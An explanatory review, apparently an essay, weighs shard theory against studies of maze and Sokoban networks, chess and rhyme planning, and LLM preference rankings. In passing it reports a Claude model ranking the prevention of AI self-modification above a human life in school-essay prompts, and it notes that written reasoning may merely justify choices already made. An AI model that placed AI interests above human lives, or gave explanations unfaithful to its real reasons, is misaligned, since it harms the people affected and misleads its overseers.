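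Turner accepted that scattering the cheese over 25 squares throughout the maze might produce something closer to a single cheese-shard that works everywhere. Shard theory can easily explain this, since a shard that earns rewards in more situations should become active in more of them. But the objection still matters, because if varied training produces an agent that pursues one thing everywhere, a network with conflicting goals may be a poor guide to systems that learn from very varied experience. The 2025 version of the task places the cheese at random with probability α and in a fixed corner otherwise, so a researcher could raise α gradually and measure how much variety it takes to remove the conflict.

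The same reader also suspected that the network was too weak to be informative. A stronger one might learn an explicit pathfinding method, like those used in satellite navigation, and its behaviour would then be easier to predict by treating it as a cheese-finder than as a set of shards. Turner thought this network was strong enough for its task. Langosco and colleagues had trained a version with only a quarter as many channels in each layer, and it also learned to get the cheese every time in training. Mini had trained new networks with the original design and found similar behaviour. But Turner agreed that explicit search would be awkward to implement in a convolutional network.

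Turner and the reader nearly made a bet about training DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a world model, on the same mazes. The reader, who proposed the experiment, gave DreamerV3 a 50 per cent chance of getting the cheese in more than 90 per cent of the new mazes, and a 20 per cent chance of getting it in more than 99 per cent. Turner would have been somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. If the mouse almost always found the cheese after the same narrow training, that would show that the conflict depends on the type of learner as well as on its history of reward.

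### Moves instead of plans

The maze experiments tested whether a network's learned influences depend on context, but they did not test shard theory's account of how shards build a plan. The network takes one image as input and outputs one move. The team did not show that it puts together a sequence of moves in advance, so there were no known plan fragments for a shard to support or oppose. Showing that a network plans at all would require other kinds of experiment.

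The team also did not discover how the influences of the cheese and the corner combine. The regression adds up weighted distances, which resembles adding up bids, but the researchers chose that form of equation, and the network may do something different. They next wanted to work out how the circuits interact to produce a decision.

There is also no sign of a veto. If something in the network blocked the pursuit of cheese beyond a certain distance, the chance of reaching the cheese should drop suddenly at that distance. Grietzer found that it declined fairly smoothly, although an average over thousands of mazes could hide sudden drops at different distances. Making the cheese steadily more attractive would help distinguish a veto from a strong negative bid, but adding the cheese vector barely changes the mouse's choices. The top-right vector does make the corner more attractive, so a researcher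 could run the test in reverse: find mazes where the mouse always goes for the cheese, then check whether a strong enough pull from the corner ever changes its course.

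## Whether trained networks build plans from pieces

Researchers have found plans inside networks other than the maze solver, and have traced how these plans grow in networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. If Pope and Turner are right, such networks should contain plan fragments that learned influences strengthen or weaken. None of the studies below tested shard theory, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

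### Sokoban and the network that plays it

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The usual research version has 8 × 8 playable squares, four boxes and four targets. Planning helps because putting the nearest box on the nearest target may block the only way to another box.

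Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a 2019 type of network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which has no built-in world model or search procedure. It has three layers of 32 channels, which map the board much as the maze network's channels map the maze. The network carries the numbers in these channels over from one move to the next and makes three updates to them, called ticks, before each move. A square's new numbers depend mostly on the old numbers at that square and its neighbours, so information spreads across the board in small steps.

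### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues guessed that the network would store its plan square by square. For each square, they asked whether a box would ever leave it again and, if so, whether the box would move up, down, left or right. They asked a similar question about the agent's movements.

They trained probes to read the answers from the network's activations. The simplest probe takes only the 32 numbers at one square in one layer. It scores each answer with a weighted sum of those numbers, using learned weights, and outputs the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers, and no activations from other squares, it could hardly work out a route by itself. Trained on 3,000 games, the probes predicted what happened in 1,000 others much better than similar probes given the board instead of the activations. Adding the neighbouring squares' activations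 made little difference, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

The answers trace routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. In the first few ticks the routes are incomplete. Each grows forward from a box and backward from a target until the two parts meet, and several routes often grow at once. The network therefore represents plan fragments, and it doesn't have to finish one route before it starts another.

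The agent also revises its plans. In one level, it initially planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have cut it off from another box. Within a few ticks, it had switched to a longer route for the box. In another level, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then redirected the one that could go elsewhere.

Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network found another route in all five examples. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for alternatives. An agent that kept comparing all the complete plans would have switched every time. They built these levels by hand to illustrate particular behaviours, so the examples don't show how often each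 behaviour occurs.

Giving the network extra computing time before it acts provides more systematic evidence. The researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which allowed 15 extra ticks. Over 1,000 games, the plan predicted the agent's later actions better as the ticks passed. They also built levels with a trap, in which pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target seals a corridor with another box and target at its far end. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three moves' worth of extra time to do so when it was 14 squares long. This makes sense if a route has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

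### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. At a chosen square, they added the probe's weights for the answer they wanted:

new activations = old activations + probe's weights for the chosen answer

They used 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short way or a long way, and 200 in which it could push a box a short way or a long way. Without interference, it took the short way. The researchers wrote "never" on squares along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route:

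| Edited plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The plan therefore helps cause the behaviour. The edits combined a push against one route with a push for another, much like bids, but the table does not report the two effects separately. The researchers also supplied the pushes themselves, so the result shows that the network responds to such influences, but not where they normally come from.

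Du and Chung (2026) partially checked these findings in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but withheld the results and internet access. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 8.33 of the original paper's 11 main findings. The agents did better at reading plans than at changing behaviour, and did not find that routes grow from both ends. The underlying language models may have been trained on the published paper, although other research systems that used some of the same models recovered less than a fifth of the findings. Chung also worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent.

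### How a route grows and how a wall weakens it

Probes can show that a plan changes, but not what changes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the cause in the connections of another DRC network, which had trained for two billion moves. They could read the plan directly from individual channels. For example, a large number at a square in a "box right" channel means a box at that square will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store parts of planned paths for the boxes or the agent.

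When the researchers erased the information these 59 channels carried over from the previous tick, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. With 37 path channels chosen at random, the reduction was 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the gap. Editing the box and agent channels made the agent take a different move in 88.1 per cent of attempts.

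A route starts when connections from the input raise the numbers next to a box, a target or the agent. Other connections then copy a high number from one square to the next in the same direction. The connections that let a route turn a corner are weaker, so the route tends to keep going straight until something stops it. This doesn't require any part of the network to represent the whole route beforehand. Each piece makes the next piece more likely, as in the greedy heuristic search that Pope and Turner attribute to people.

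Walls and other boundaries instead add negative numbers to the path channels, which normally stops a route from continuing into the boundary. If a route has already grown into a dead end, the negative numbers spread back along the route and erase it piece by piece.

In one level, a route growing back from a target reaches a junction and continues straight because the connections for going straight are stronger. It meets a wall, turns, and meets another wall. The negative numbers from the second wall travel back to the junction and weaken the straight route, so a route that turns at the junction replaces it and eventually joins the route growing from the box. When the researchers made the negative numbers at the second wall positive, the bad route remained, and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

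Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this intervention in 512 levels. They chose moments when a piece of a route lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making that square positive preserved the piece 85.1 per cent of the time in the channels that store moves far in the future, and 48.9 per cent in the channels for the next few moves. They attribute the lower figure partly to the short-term channels' other uses of negative numbers, such as suppression between competing routes.

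This differs from the pruning in the human planning game, where a large loss made people less likely to look at what came after it. In the Sokoban network, an obstacle at the end of a route weakens the steps that lead there. Both leave some plans unfinished, but the network must first follow the route far enough to reach the obstacle.

### How the network chooses between routes

If a box can reach its target by going either down then right or right then down, both routes may grow at once. They conflict at the box's square, where the channels for down and right are both active. Each channel suppresses the other, so the stronger one gains until the weaker one shuts off. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

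Of the possible rules for combining bids, the network's comes closest to taking the option with the highest total. At each square, the influences on each direction add up, and the strongest direction then suppresses the others. But the network does this locally while the routes are still growing, rather than scoring complete plans and comparing them. Other networks could use the other rules, as could parts of this one that the researchers did not explain.

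A route's strength also does not match the reward. In training, the agent received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. A planner that used these scores would rate a long route lower than a short one, but here the numbers along a route do not fall in proportion to its length. The network usually chooses short routes because they finish growing first.

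The researchers showed this by filling in all but the last two squares of each of two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one lacked two, the network chose the shorter one. The preference for short routes therefore comes from the way plans grow. This clearly illustrates Turner's distinction between influences that steer a search and a score that the search maximises, although it concerns efficiency rather than a value such as caring about diamonds.

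Some of the suppression comes close to a veto. Suppose one box must go right through a square now and another must later go down from the same square. The network stores the later push in a long-term channel and keeps it out of the short-term channel until the first push is over. It does this with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies an incoming signal:

stored activation ≈ constant + signal × gate

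A signal of 0.9 adds 0.45 when the gate is at 0.5, but only 0.009 when the gate is at 0.01. Because the signal cannot exceed 1, it cannot get the later push into the short-term channel while the gate is at 0.01. But the gate's setting depends on a weighted sum of influences, and enough support there could open it. The block also ends after the first push, so it postpones a plan fragment without rejecting it. A network can evidently learn a mechanism for vetoes, but nobody has found a value in this network that uses it.

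### One goal, pursued through many local influences

Targets, walls, boxes and competing routes all affect a plan in the Sokoban network, and the researchers found no central part that rates finished plans. The network does output an estimate of future reward, but Taufeeque and colleagues think it gets this estimate by counting the active squares in its plan. If so, the network derives the estimate from the plan and doesn't use it to choose the plan.

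These influences are not clear evidence for shard theory over a single evaluator. A wall detector is not a value, because it only supplies the fact that a box cannot go somewhere, which any competent planner needs whatever its goal. All of these influences also help with the same task of getting boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, which rates each possible action in each situation. They describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, the AI safety term for a trained system that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. Their description is closer to the single-goal account than to Pope and Turner's.

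The network can pursue one goal and still build its plans from pieces, strengthening some and suppressing others. The studies support the claim that trained networks can plan in the way shard theorists describe, and count against the idea that planning requires ranking complete plans. They provide little evidence about whether several values take part, because the training gave the network no values that could conflict.

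Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and the connections that extend routes in four more networks that they trained separately, so the mechanism does not depend on one particular training run. Most of these networks also had the pattern of mutual suppression. But they all share the DRC design, in which information passes mainly between neighbouring squares, so it is natural for them to build routes square by square. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network of another design and preliminary evidence in a simplified Pac-Man game, but they do not give the same account of the connections in either case.

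The explanation is also incomplete. The network sometimes switches plans when the agent starts one square away or an obstacle changes shape slightly, even though the best plan is still the same. This is a kind of context dependence, but nothing connects it to separate values or different past rewards, and it may just come from an imperfect heuristic.

### Looking ahead in chess

Earlier evidence of planning came from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose neural network can suggest strong moves without an explicit search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) showed that the network represents future moves in tactical puzzles and uses them to choose its next move. The study examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz,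 2025) later reported that the network considers alternative sequences of moves, can process positions up to seven moves ahead, and varies its look-ahead greatly from position to position.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors (general tendencies to prefer some moves) can override look-ahead. So at least two kinds of influence affect the choice, and they can favor different moves. But both come from training to play good chess, so they are more like two ways of judging how to win than two different goals.

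### Planning a rhyme

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* presented the result as a challenge to the view that language models are merely sophisticated autocomplete.

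The researchers broke the network's activity into features, patterns that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for possible end words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model end the line with "habit" instead, and the words leading up to the rhyme changed to fit. When the researchers suppressed the original plan and activated a feature for another word, such as "green", the model ended its line with the new word in 70 per cent of cases across 25 poems.

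Here the plan fragment is the line's end word, with the words before it left open. Candidate end words compete, and the winner affects the words leading up to it. This resembles a shard that sets a subgoal and leaves the planner to fill in the details. But a good end word must both rhyme and make sense, and the experiment does not show whether separate circuits evaluate rhyme and sense or one evaluation combines them. Even separate circuits would serve the single task of writing a suitable line.

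In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model's representation of a future word shows planning only if it causes the model to produce that word later, which they call forward planning, and also shapes the words before it, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent "Austin" early, but this doesn't meet the second condition if the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

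They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, on unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to write "an" instead of the more common "a". Only the largest model reliably wrote "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a".

Planning features for words like "accountant" caused much of the difference. When Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero, the models became worse at choosing "an", while their choice of "a" hardly changed. When they multiplied the features by five in cases where a model had failed, it became much more likely to write "an". The middle-sized models also had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded. A planned word that needs "an" therefore competes with a habit of writing "a", and the outcome depends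 on how strongly the context activates the plan. Of these findings, this one looks most like competing bids, though an ordinary next-word predictor with a strong default would behave the same way.

Longer plans were rarer. The researchers gave the models 985 first lines of couplets. The larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often identified one in advance, but they seldom worked backward from it to shape the line. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?* (2026), found a similar gap between representing a rhyme and using it. In all three model families they tested, probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. When they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information.

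*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results, with both forward and backward planning across 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, and mechanisms similar to Claude's. The three studies used different tests and different sets of models, so it is unclear how common such planning is.

### A planning network with conflicting rewards

The maze network had contextual influences, but it isn't known to have made plans. The Sokoban networks have visible plans but only one task, so an experiment could look for both plans and contextual influences by training a DRC network on a version of Sokoban that also rewards it for something that interferes with moving the boxes.

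Suppose that some squares contain coins. The agent earns 1 point for each box it delivers and 1 point for each coin still intact at the end of the level, but a box crushes any coin it passes over. The rules never change, but levels with brick walls usually have many boxes and few coins, and levels with stone walls usually have the reverse. For half of the networks, the experimenters would swap the two kinds of wall. The kind of wall never affects the reward, but it indicates whether boxes or coins have usually mattered more.

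The test levels would offer a short route that crushes a coin and a detour that spares it. Suppose each move loses the agent 0.1 points and sparing the coin is worth 1 point. Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, an agent that maximised the training reward would accept detours of up to nine extra moves and be indifferent at ten, whether the walls were stone or brick. If reward had built a coin-shard that stone walls help to activate, the network should accept longer detours between stone walls than between brick ones.

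That result would show that the influence of coins depends on context, but someone could still write a utility function in which coins are worth more near stone. The agent's behavior on a board with stone on one side and brick on the other would be harder to explain this way. The agent might begin a detour on the stone side, cross to the brick side, then turn back and crush the coin. It would then have reached a result that it could have reached in fewer moves, which no fixed preference about coins, boxes and moves would explain. An agent that foresaw its own change of course should not start the detour, so this test would also show how far ahead the network accounts for its own shifting influences.

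The researchers would have to examine how coins and boxes affect a route as the network builds it, because behaviour alone could not distinguish separate shards from one evaluator whose judgements depend on context. If there is one evaluator, some set of activations should respond in the same way whether a route gets worse because it crushes a coin or because it strands a box, and editing those activations should change the plan in both cases. If there are separate shards, the two influences should reach the path channels by different connections and meet only there. Blocking the connections that carry the coins' influence should then leave the network planning well for boxes, and a probe should confirm that it still represents where the coins are. The probe matters because the maze experiments could not show whether their edits removed the network's pursuit of cheese or only hid the cheese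 from it.

The timing of any opposition would also be informative, because on Pope and Turner's account a coin-shard would not oppose a route until the growing plan shows that it will cross a coin. The researchers could check whether negative numbers appear at the coin's square and spread back along the route, as they do from a wall. To look for a veto, they could strengthen the connections that extend box routes and see whether any amount of strengthening sends a box over the coin.

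The experiment looks feasible given how much training the earlier ones needed. Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million moves, and its plans took shape within the first 50 million. In the longer training run that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, directions began to suppress each other after about 19 million. Researchers could therefore train enough copies to tell the effects of reward from those of chance. If they found no separate influences, the result would be harder to interpret, because two rewards in the same game may be simple enough for a network to merge into one score. Varying how often boxes and coins appear together in training would show whether that merging depends on experience.

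## Whether language models choose as one evaluator or as many

Researchers have recorded millions of choices in which large language models weigh one consideration against another. If a model judges everything by one fixed standard, a single ranking should predict its choices, apart from random errors. If different shards become active in different situations, the ranking should change with the situation.

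### Fitting one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a ranking in 23 models, none newer than 2024. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a ten per cent fall in global poverty, and showed each model two at a time. The prompt asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only the answers A and B. They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

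They then fitted a utility function to these frequencies. Their method assumes that a model's utility for an outcome varies randomly around a fixed average, μ, with a typical spread of σ:

probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x 76 per cent of the time. If both spreads are 0.25, it should choose x more than 99 per cent of the time. The researchers fitted the averages and spreads to the observed choices, then tested them on pairs they had left out of the fitting.

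Larger models fitted this description better. If a model chose between outcomes by tossing a coin, 25 per cent of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

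*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applied the same method to seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. One ranking per topic predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of held-out choices about religions, animals, countries and policies.

These results show that the models don't answer haphazardly, but not that they have a single internal evaluator, since many fixed bids can add up to a consistent score. Probes recovered the fitted utilities from the larger models' activations, but they could presumably recover a sum of bids just as well.

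It is also unclear how much the rankings guide what models do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to improve their performance and found no reliable effect. *Do LLMs have desires* explains that such a test is hard to set up because it needs tasks where a model doesn't already do its best. Telling models to give their best effort improved some persuasive essays and grant abstracts, but not their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. If promising a preferred outcome doesn't improve the essays, the rankings may mainly describe how a model answers questions about its preferences.

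### Changing the wording

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the question after long software records. But the order of the options did matter. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was option A, though it always took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. The researchers conclude that a model defaults to one letter when it is indifferent, and they average over both orders to remove the effect. Position could equally act as a small bid that decides close choices, and averaging would hide that too.

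*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 30 models that chose between short-term and long-term options. In several model families, swapping the options often reversed the answer when the time horizon was one to five years. The choice may simply be closest at those horizons.

Mazeika and colleagues' most controversial results were exchange rates between lives. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

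U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. When a is 1, a difference of 2.3 means that ten lives in one country count as much as one in the other. Halving the difference reduces the rate from 10 to about 3. Exchange rates can therefore change greatly while the ranking stays the same.

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A reader ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in which each option also stated that the people in the other option would die. The preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. The reader suggested that the original wording amounted to a question about which piece of news was better. News that an American has recovered from malaria is partly bad, because it may mean that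 malaria is spreading in the United States, whereas a case in Nigeria is no surprise. A single evaluator with fixed values would also respond differently to the two wordings, so the reader's result weakens the claim about exchange rates but is not evidence for shards.

Logically equivalent wordings are a better test. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose option B 4.3 per cent of the time in one version and 68.8 per cent in the other. Similarly, the surgeon's patient reacts differently to a survival rate and a death rate. A fixed utility function over outcomes cannot explain the difference in the models' choices unless they misunderstood one version.

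Some choices are more stable. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine openly available models about flights, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most likely choices stayed the same when the wording, order and sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, were changed. The models disagreed widely, so which model was asked mattered more than the wording. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models were coherent about the economic content of a choice but still responded to economically irrelevant features.

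### Changing the setting

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the model's task rather than just the wording of the question. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task specified. They fitted a separate utility function for each setting.

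The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two settings, where 1 means an identical order. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was about 2.5 times as large in one setting as in another. In a related experiment on countries using Llama 3.3 70B, changing the setting had a significant effect in 37 per cent of comparisons, against 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the temperature.

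Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models. In a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other settings. Trhlik and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, whose preferences shifted substantially depending on who asked and how, though that test covered only a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

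An earlier study of value conflicts, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), found that the preceding questions can reverse a model's priorities. When choosing between patients, GPT-4o and a Claude 3.5 model put drinking habits before age if they could still see their earlier cases, but put age first if they saw each case separately. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), which used more than 300,000 value conflicts, mainly reports disagreements between twelve models rather than changes within one.

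Shard theory would predict the changes within one model, but role-play could also produce them. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as particular politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. A model writing a Reddit post may likewise be predicting what a Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model's preferences changed or its guess about what the user expects did. They also suspect that the differences come from the varied text used in initial training rather than from later training to behave well. If so, finding that models really have contextual values would not show that reward built those values, as it does in Pope and Turner's account.

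### One noisy ordering or several

Most researchers who fit utilities treat inconsistent answers as random errors around one ordering. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption in seven openly available models. The models compared jokes, city populations and isotope half-lives, and chose whom a runaway car should kill.

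The test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses X over Y and Y over Z, each at least half the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. Choices based on fixed utilities, with the same kind of independent error for every item, always satisfy this rule. In nearly all cases, the models violated it significantly more than such errors could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

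A model can break the rule without its preferences forming a cycle. If it chooses X over Y 90 per cent of the time, Y over Z 90 per cent and X over Z 70 per cent, the ranking X, Y, Z still predicts its usual answer to every question. This is one way to reconcile the result with the good fits in *Utility Engineering*.

The test also doesn't rule out Mazeika and colleagues' version of the single ordering, which lets each outcome's utility have its own spread. Suppose X, Y and Z have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, with spreads of 0.1 for X and Y and 3 for Z. The model will almost always choose X over Y, but will choose X over Z only about 63 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about Z's utility is enough to break the rule, without a second ordering.

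Cycles are harder to explain this way. Chawla and colleagues give an example from the model GPT-OSS 20B, which sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

The researchers propose that a model has several consistent orderings and draws one at random for each answer. If the model draws each of the three rankings in the earlier voting example a third of the time, it will choose X over Y two times in three, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. This proposal is close to Chan's rule, under which an agent picks a shard at random and does what that shard favours. In Lang's version, the agent adds up fixed bids before choosing at random, so its choices would obey the transitivity rule.

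To test the proposal, Chawla and colleagues left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases, several orderings predicted at least as well as one. The gains were largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The effective number of orderings, which is 1 when a single ordering has all the weight, varied greatly:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations |
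|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The city population results suggest that not every ordering is a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third of 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, which looks like confusion about a fact. Chawla and colleagues also say that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models, and that errors correlated across comparisons could produce similar data. Their models were fairly small, and the newer and larger Gemma had a single ordering for the moral dilemmas, though not for the jokes.

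### What the hot-mess study measured

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured a different kind of inconsistency. They asked whether an AI that fails tends to make the same mistake every time or different mistakes on different attempts. They divided its error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

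An error-incoherence of 0 means that the mistakes are always the same, and 1 means that they are entirely random. In programming tasks, for example, code either passes a given test (1) or fails it (0):

| How often the code passes | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

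For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that rarely fails therefore scores as highly incoherent, because the measure describes only the mistakes it still makes.

This measure of incoherence also doesn't detect cycles of preference. A model that always chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X would not vary between attempts, while a model with one fixed utility function and a lot of noise would vary a lot. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* complains that the paper and its publicity switch between this technical meaning and the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, defended simple definitions that people can measure. When a critic asked whether to feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, he replied that this would be a much better position to be in.

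The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

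Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain this pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each science question and software repair into shorter and longer halves. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Even so, uncertainty about the answer may lead to both longer attempts and more varied answers. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly in all but Sonnet 4, which suggests that length by itself is not the cause. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* likewise argues that the experiments do not establish the conclusion about length.

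Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their mistakes on easy general-knowledge questions became less random. On the hardest questions, their mistakes stayed about as random or became more so, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

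Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that capable systems converge on one goal, because most of the tasks had a correct answer and tested ability rather than values. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that Hägele and colleagues' measure combines failures with different causes. Random switching between shards could be one such cause, but the data don't distinguish it from the others. The models are also dated, since the research was from the summer of 2025.

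### Written reasoning before and after a choice

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. They raise an option, list reasons for and against it, and sometimes reject it outright, which closely resembles bidding and vetoing. But this written reasoning may only justify a choice the model has already made for other reasons.

The reader who reworded the questions about lives found a possible example. GPT-4o-mini chose $30 over saving a life 68 per cent of the time when the money was option B, and explained that the money offered a tangible benefit. When the reader swapped the options, the model almost always chose to save the life, and explained that a life has immeasurable value. The model didn't mention the order of the options in either explanation, although the order had changed its answer. Mazeika could not reproduce the preference for the money, and the reader later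 got different probabilities from identical prompts, so this is an illustration, not a firm result. The model also gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice.

Mazeika reported that the exchange rates between lives moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering, and he agreed that the models do not have a single utility function. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* concludes from this that the whole effect disappears in reasoning models, which is a stronger claim than his. His result suggests that reasoning brings in considerations that a quick answer leaves out, but it doesn't show that those considerations are separate shards, because a single evaluator could also change its verdict after noticing more.

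However, at least one apparent effect of reasoning came largely from the prompt. Pfeffer and colleagues had reported that o1-mini, which reasons before answering, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which does not, to trolley problems, in which a person can save several people by letting one die. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) corrected several flaws in the original wording, and GPT-4o then gave utilitarian answers 99 to 100 per cent of the time, as the reasoning models did.

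Trhlik and colleagues looked at when their models committed to an option in their written reasoning. In news articles, the models did so about halfway through, and could then use much of the remaining text only to defend or elaborate on their choice. In video scripts, and when they had no task, they waited until the final third. They may still have decided earlier, since a model can settle on a word internally before writing it, as the rhyming experiments showed. The researchers also found broadly the same effects of setting when the models had to answer immediately, so written reasoning cannot be the only source of those effects.

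A researcher could test whether a model's written reasoning affects its choice by moving that reasoning from one setting to another. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually protects the AI in a school essay and saves the person in a news article. The researcher could insert the reasoning from the news article into the school essay, remove its verdict and let the model finish. If the model now saves the person, the written considerations influence its choice. The researcher could then delete these one at a time to see whether each adds a little support, like a bid, or whether a single objection can rule out an option regardless of the other considerations.
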